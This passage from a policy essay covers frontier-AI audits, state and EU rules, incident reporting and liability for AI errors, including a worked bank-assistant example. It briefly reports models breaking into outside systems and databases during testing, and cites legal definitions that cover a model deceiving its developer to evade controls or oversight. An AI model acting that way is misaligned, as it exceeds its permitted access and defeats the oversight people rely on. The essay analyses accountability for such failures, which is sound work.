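The exemption for safer models makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It works badly when benchmarks are saturated, because they could hide a large improvement in a model's hacking ability. The exemption for developers that can't find qualified evaluators is easier to abuse, since the developer judges who is qualified, though it has to justify the absence of evaluators to the AI Office. A developer that already has METR or Apollo Research working on its premises would struggle to argue that it couldn't find anyone.

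Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also make a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can end an embedded evaluator's access but not the Commission's powers, which are therefore much more like a bank supervisor's.

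The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, and an amendment in July 2026 delayed them. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. If a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the system's provider will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, but for most uses the provider can do this assessment itself. Vietnam's AI law is stricter on this point. According to the law firm Cooley, it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

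### California: promises that the state can't easily check

California's SB 53 was the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part.

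California's SB 53 omits the audits and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. It also omits that bill's pre-training safety procedures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general write detailed rules, and that the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the Legislature instead. Legislators will therefore have to pass another law to change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

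The law makes a developer's promises binding, but the state may not find out when the developer breaks them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model for two weeks before release for help with biological weapons, then cuts this to three days to beat a rival. It could still truthfully report in its summary that it ran the tests and found no serious risk. ARI points out that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions to discover the breach. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

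*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose information that legislators can use in later laws. Some of that evidence has emerged in the year since it passed, as models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

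Singer and colleagues argue that much depends on how California carries out the law, including which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports. The level of detail seems especially important, because officials can check a framework that names a test, a threshold and a response, but not one that only promises "appropriate safeguards". Singer and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

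Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI, and another writer joined the California office that receives incident reports.

### New York: the audit that legislators dropped

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the final law does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, which they did the following year in a second bill, S.8828. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended act as one of three state laws built on the same template.

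New York still requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against those risks. SB 53 contains the same requirement. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate. A developer could perhaps comply by stating that it seldom uses third parties.

The amendment also changed which models New York's law covers, and some summaries don't reflect this. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists New York's thresholds as $100 million in computing costs and 100 deaths or injuries. Those figures match the bill as legislators first passed it, before they adopted California's thresholds.

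### Illinois: a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer can develop or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, the security of unreleased models, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.

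The yearly audit starts on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR received from Anthropic, would disqualify an auditor.

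The Act also doesn't explicitly ban auditors from reviewing their own work, as California's AB 1405 does. It requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", and the independence rules in those standards may fill the gap. However, accountants wrote those standards for company accounts, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

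The auditor has a right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. This improves on voluntary arrangements, in which an assessor has to ask for access. But the developer can restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect secrets, though an auditor who leaves with few notes may find it hard to defend the report later.

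The Act requires the auditor to examine compliance only with section 10, which covers the company's framework, its reports on models, the summaries it sends to the state and its public statements. Several law firms describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15 and the protection of whistleblowers is in section 20, so an auditor could leave both out. The auditor would still have to check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

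Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow.

Even state officials who ask to see the report get access only "with redactions" under the Act. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would need some reason to bring one. METR was at least able to tell readers whether its findings about Anthropic depended on redacted evidence. SB 315 gives auditors no explicit right to do this, though such a right would be easy to add.

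### What "substantially complied" lets an auditor conclude

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. The Act doesn't define the phrase.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, but the developer tests only 11 of the 12 models it releases. One auditor might consider 92% substantial compliance, while another might disagree if the untested model was the most capable. Either auditor would have to describe the missed test and the company's explanation if they considered it a material deviation. Readers will therefore probably learn more from the list of deviations than from the overall verdict.

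A larger problem is that developers write their own frameworks. The Act requires them to describe their thresholds and safeguards but sets no minimum for either. Suppose two companies each find that its new model gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and both release their models anyway.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework promises | To hold back any such model until safeguards block the help | That senior leaders will review any such result |
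| What the company did | Released the model without the safeguards | Held a one-hour meeting, then released the model without safeguards |
| What the auditor can conclude | The company broke its framework in a material way | The company followed its framework |

Company B gets the better report because it promised less. Company A could have avoided its bad report by weakening its framework before the release. The Act would have required it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't forbid a company from lowering its own standard.

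Companies have other reasons to be vague. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit, and advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege in the audit. Lawyers who expect annual audits will probably prefer promises that are easy to keep.

The auditor can still criticise Company B on some grounds. Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If Company B told the public that the model gave no help with viruses, the auditor could report a violation even though the company had followed its framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This assessment might reveal that Company B's head of safety opposed the release and had no power to delay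 it.

A finding of substantial compliance is evidence that a company mostly did what it said it would do, not that it promised enough or that its model is safe. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, auditors would also compare a company's practices with the best in the industry. Illinois could add that comparison, which would show that Company B's promise is weak. Auditors would then disagree about which practices are best, but at least they would be disagreeing about the risk rather than the paperwork.

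### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the name uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that term. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking.
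2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The Accord's design is sensible, and banks have long organised their risk management in a similar way. It also improves on SB 315 by having the auditor ask whether the controls work. Company B's one-hour meeting would satisfy its framework but would be hard to defend as a working control against biological weapons.

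The agreement's weakness is that nothing compels a company to carry it out well. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The text mentions that laws or regulations may follow. For now, the agreement continues American self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

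Desai objects that the Accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore claim to have kept the same commitment even if one hired a team of specialists, gave them months of access and let them criticise freely, while the other hired the firm that designed its controls and limited the work to the controls most likely to pass.

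Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties before starting work, and have their own quality independently reviewed. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another working auditor, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that would gain from such rules, but the gap they describe is plain from the Accord's terms.

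In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies had since agreed to some dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

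Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will apply. The auditor could use the time to learn how the company works. But the company might also ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

State law may give the Accord some force that it lacks on its own. SB 53 and SB 315 prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A state attorney general could have a case against a company that announced an independent auditor had approved its controls when no such audit had taken place. A company that hired a weak auditor and described the work accurately would face little risk of such a case.

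### Two proposals in Congress

Congress had passed no equivalent federal law by early December 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require two audits a year by licensed firms. The bill would resolve Desai's main objection.

Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove, given how uncertain even METR and Anthropic's staff are about what Anthropic's models might do. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough"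 and promised to rewrite it.

Either proposal could affect the Illinois audit. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws regulating AI developers, and a federal law could override SB 315. SB 315 also lets developers follow a federal rule instead if state officials find the two substantially equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois and match the state's rules on reporting incidents. A law requiring two audits a year by licensed firms might qualify, depending on what the auditors had to examine. The Accord can't qualify in its present form because it doesn't legally require an audit.

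## Who answers when a system fails

A customer asks her bank's assistant what it would cost to send $40,000 to Portugal. The assistant replies that the bank charges a flat $25, but the bank also charges 3%, so the transfer costs her $1,225. A rival bank would have charged $225.

The customer complains. The bank rents its model from a developer, and an auditor examined the assistant in November, four months before the mistake.

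| | What it controlled | What it knew | What records it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, and when to replace it | That it had released a new version the day before, but not what the bank charges | Version history, test results, notices to customers |
| Bank | The instructions, the price list, and whether the assistant stayed on | Its own fees, earlier complaints, and the developer's notice of the new version | Conversation logs, changes to instructions, fee tests |
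| Auditor | What it examined, and how it worded its report | How the bank's controls worked in November | Notes on the evidence it checked |

At least four faults could have produced the same wrong answer. If the assistant found last year's price list, the log of the text it retrieved will show the old page. If it found the right page but left out the percentage charge, the log will show both charges, while the reply will include only one. If an employee had told the assistant to answer every fee question with a single number, the history of its instructions will show that. Or the new model may be worse at reading price lists than the old one.

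AIUC recommends that banks keep records of what a system received, retrieved, did and sent, along with any human approvals. It warns against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Suppose the log shows that the system had the right page and was running the new model. The bank asks each version the same question 200 times. The old model leaves out the percentage twice and the new one 30 times, so the change of model almost certainly made the mistake more likely. But the developer had given two weeks' notice, and the bank's staff didn't repeat the fee test, although the bank's own policy required it after any such change. The developer could fairly reply that it never promised its model would read this bank's price list correctly.

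In its November report, the auditor wrote that staff repeated the fee test after every model change. That conclusion was sound at the time if the auditor's notes show that it checked the last three changes and found a test for each. If the auditor only read the policy, it didn't have enough evidence to say that staff had run the tests.

### Monitoring after release

The bank could have caught the fault before many customers acted on it. It handles ten million conversations a month, or about 333,000 a day. If one in 1,000 concerns a transfer abroad and the new model gets 15% of those wrong, about 50 customers a day get a wrong answer.

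Staff who read 500 random conversations a day would see a wrong answer about transfers only once every 13 days on average, by which time more than 600 customers would have received one. If they instead read 50 conversations about transfers each day, they would almost certainly find the problem on the first day. Monitoring therefore works better when staff focus on the topics where mistakes do the most harm.

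AIUC wants financial firms to classify failures and near misses the same way, by cause, consequence and time to detection. If a new version of a model caused failures at ten banks that rent it, the banks could quickly identify the cause by comparing their records.

Cooley notes that the EU requires providers of certain high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The fee assistant probably falls outside that requirement, so the bank's reasons for monitoring it would come from its regulator, its contracts and the cost of complaints.

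### Which incidents developers must report

The laws on frontier models concern much larger harms. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois law use the same definition of a critical safety incident. The EU has a broader one for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

| | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
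|---|---|---|---|
| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk; access to or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | As in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
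| Illinois | As in California | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| EU | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", which the Code turns into 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

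In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Law firms disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins in Illinois. Latham & Watkins says the law takes effect in January 2027, while Cooley says all its requirements start in 2028. Latham's reading fits the text better, because legislators applied the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit.

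The deadlines also start at different moments. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If engineers notice odd behaviour on Monday but don't have good evidence until noon on Wednesday, the report is due by noon on Saturday. California counts from "discovering" the incident, which gives a developer that investigates slowly more time to report.

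The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the state laws' category for model weights would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. Late in the bill's progress, legislators narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the EU Code, stolen weights count as a cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

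The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count in the three states only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes. The bank's wrong answer doesn't count anywhere in the table.

The three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials will publish yearly summaries without names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary may have to be vague to avoid identifying one. The public can also report incidents, but officials have to review only the developers' reports.

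### Fines and whistleblowers

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier draft set the limit at $10 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York and Illinois also limit fines to $1 million for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the EU AI Act, its maximum fine would be $600 million, or 3% of its worldwide revenue.

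Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones, those with more than $500 million in revenue, face civil penalties for failing to do so. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on a breach of their acts, but victims in all three states keep their rights under other laws. In New York, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

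Officials depend partly on employees to tell them about violations. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates on any investigation.

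If a developer then fires the employee, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. This protection is strong, but it doesn't cover most of a company's staff, because they don't work on these risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the new duties are legally binding, so California's general protection for people who report lawbreaking applies as well. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that the company had broken its own framework, which before SB 53 would only have meant breaking a promise.

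The Illinois General Assembly included similar protections for safety staff. New York's final law has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### The European Commission's inquiries

In October 2026 the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins during testing that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the Commission's new powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The Office's questions cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

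The Commission has not opened a formal investigation, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that it was preparing to open one, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the models broke into any organisations in the EU.

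Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

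The Commission's case would be easier if the same model later went on sale in Europe, because the developer must then have assessed its systemic risks, and a break-in during testing is obvious evidence about them. Fining a company for the break-ins themselves looks harder. The break-ins happened before the Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026, which may give the companies another defence. If the exemption does apply, the Commission has little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

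### A chatbot's promise in court

The bank's customer needs $1,000 rather than an investigation in Brussels. A Canadian tribunal decided a similar dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a traveller could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

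Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt, the customer, didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

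This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence in its defence. But the reasoning applies well to the bank's case. The customer saved a screenshot, she had no reason to doubt the answer, and the bank chose to let the assistant quote fees. A court would award her $1,000, the extra cost compared with the rival, if it asked what she would have done without the bad advice, or $1,200 if it held the bank to the price it quoted.

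The customer would find it harder to sue the developer than to sue the bank. She has no contract with the developer, and without one, courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The bank can try to recover its costs under its own contract with the developer. The amount is small for one customer, but if 600 customers lost $1,000 each, the bank would owe $600,000, and a clause limiting the developer's liability to a few months' fees could leave the bank to pay most of it.

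The auditor is even better protected. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence after the firm approved an insolvent company's accounts. The judges feared that one careless mistake could make auditors liable to an unlimited number of strangers. Courts have since allowed some exceptions, mostly where the auditor knew who would rely on its work. An AI auditor that reports only to the bank would therefore have a good defence against the bank's customers, though the bank could sue.

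### What a passed audit proves

To win a negligence claim, a customer generally has to show that the bank owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. An audit mainly concerns whether the bank took enough care. The November report is some evidence that the bank ran its controls properly that month, but it can't show that anyone repeated the fee test in March.

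American courts have long held that a company can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case a federal appeals court held the owners of these two tugs liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a company can pass an audit against a weak standard and still be negligent.

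California's SB 813 takes a similar position. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. Failing to meet one of these standards doesn't create liability on its own, according to the text at GovBuddy. The provision doesn't say the company must have passed the audit, so an audit could also help the customer. If the auditor had warned in November that staff sometimes skipped the fee test and the bank had done nothing, her lawyer would want the jury to read the report.

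### When software counts as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The maker of a defective component, such as the model inside a larger system, can be liable too. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control.

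A court can order the company to hand over evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These rules would help patients or drivers who do not know how an AI system works.

They wouldn't help the bank's customer, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Claims over bad advice may also fail because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. If a health chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, its maker could argue that the information caused the harm, and the patient would reply that software which calculates the wrong dose is defective. Courts will have to decide how broadly the exclusion applies.

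In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. For a system that isn't high-risk, such as the fee assistant, the presumption would have applied only when the court found that link excessively difficult to prove. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claims still fall under national law. The bank's customer may not have lost much, since the bank's logs would probably settle the question, but the presumption would have helped people harmed by companies with poor records.

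### Insurance

An insurer has an interest in good evidence because it loses money when it believes a false claim of safety. Suppose the bank has a 4% chance each year of a $600,000 fee error, for an average annual loss of $24,000. If an audit leads the bank to retest automatically after every new model and this cuts the chance to 1%, the average loss falls to $6,000. An insurer could then reduce the premium by up to $18,000, which would more than cover a $10,000 audit.

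Insurance can create demand for assurance, and strict assurance in particular, even where no law requires it. A certifier has less incentive to be strict if it earns a commission on the policy while another company pays the claims.

Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and independent of one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1% chance of losing $2 million in a year. It should expect about ten claims a year, totaling $20 million, and a $40 million reserve would cover every claim in more than 99% of years. If the banks all rent the same model and the losses come from a single fault that hits them all at once, expected claims are still $20 million a year. But the insurer would owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other, when its reserve would cover only 2% of the claims.

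Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so a bank's general policy could easily fail to cover its AI assistant.

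AIUC suggests that financial firms and regulators make shared exposure easier to see by tracking how many institutions depend on the same model and how long it would take to detect and reverse its mistakes. A developer can't collect that information alone, because it may not know what each customer uses its model for.

Insurance also works less well for catastrophes, because developers have little financial reason to buy cover for damages they could never pay. A developer worth $100 billion, for example, can't pay $1 trillion. The US government requires nuclear power operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to a legal limit. A similar scheme for frontier developers would give each one a reason to care about its rivals' safety, but the public would still bear any losses above the limit.

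### Should an audit protect a company from lawsuits?

A company that commissions an honest audit takes a legal risk. If the auditor finds a fault and the company doesn't fix it, there is a document showing that the company knew. A rival that doesn't commission an audit has no such document. Some people therefore want a safe harbour that would protect audited companies from certain lawsuits.

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposed in 2025 that developers could join a licensed private oversight body in exchange for protection from liability when other people misuse their models. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some claims for injury and property damage, but legislators later removed that provision. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a similar defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme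 follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

The danger is that companies would shop for the easiest audit. Suppose a developer expects $5 million in damages and can choose between two approved auditors. The strict one charges $600,000 and requires $2 million of repairs, which would cut the expected damages to $1 million. The lenient one charges $200,000 and requires no repairs.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
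|---|---|---|
| Audit and repairs | $2.6 million | $0.2 million |
| Expected damages without a safe harbour | $1 million | $5 million |
| Total cost without a safe harbour | $3.6 million | $5.2 million |
| Total cost with a full safe harbour | $2.6 million | $0.2 million |

Without protection, the developer saves money by hiring the strict auditor, but full protection makes the lenient auditor much cheaper than the strict one and leaves the victims to bear the $5 million. The safe harbour would produce more audits but remove the main financial reason to want a good one.

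A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditor and withdrawing protection from companies whose auditors proved careless. But it would have to recognise a weak audit before the harm occurred, and few standards for doing so have been agreed yet. Ohio's defence at least relies on frameworks published before the law.

A narrower protection would deal with the original worry. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing that evidence would discourage repairs. Legislators could give similar treatment to faults that an audit finds and the company fixes by a set deadline. The bank could then let its auditor search thoroughly without every repaired fault becoming evidence against it in a later lawsuit. The customer could still use her screenshot, the conversation log and the missing fee test from March.
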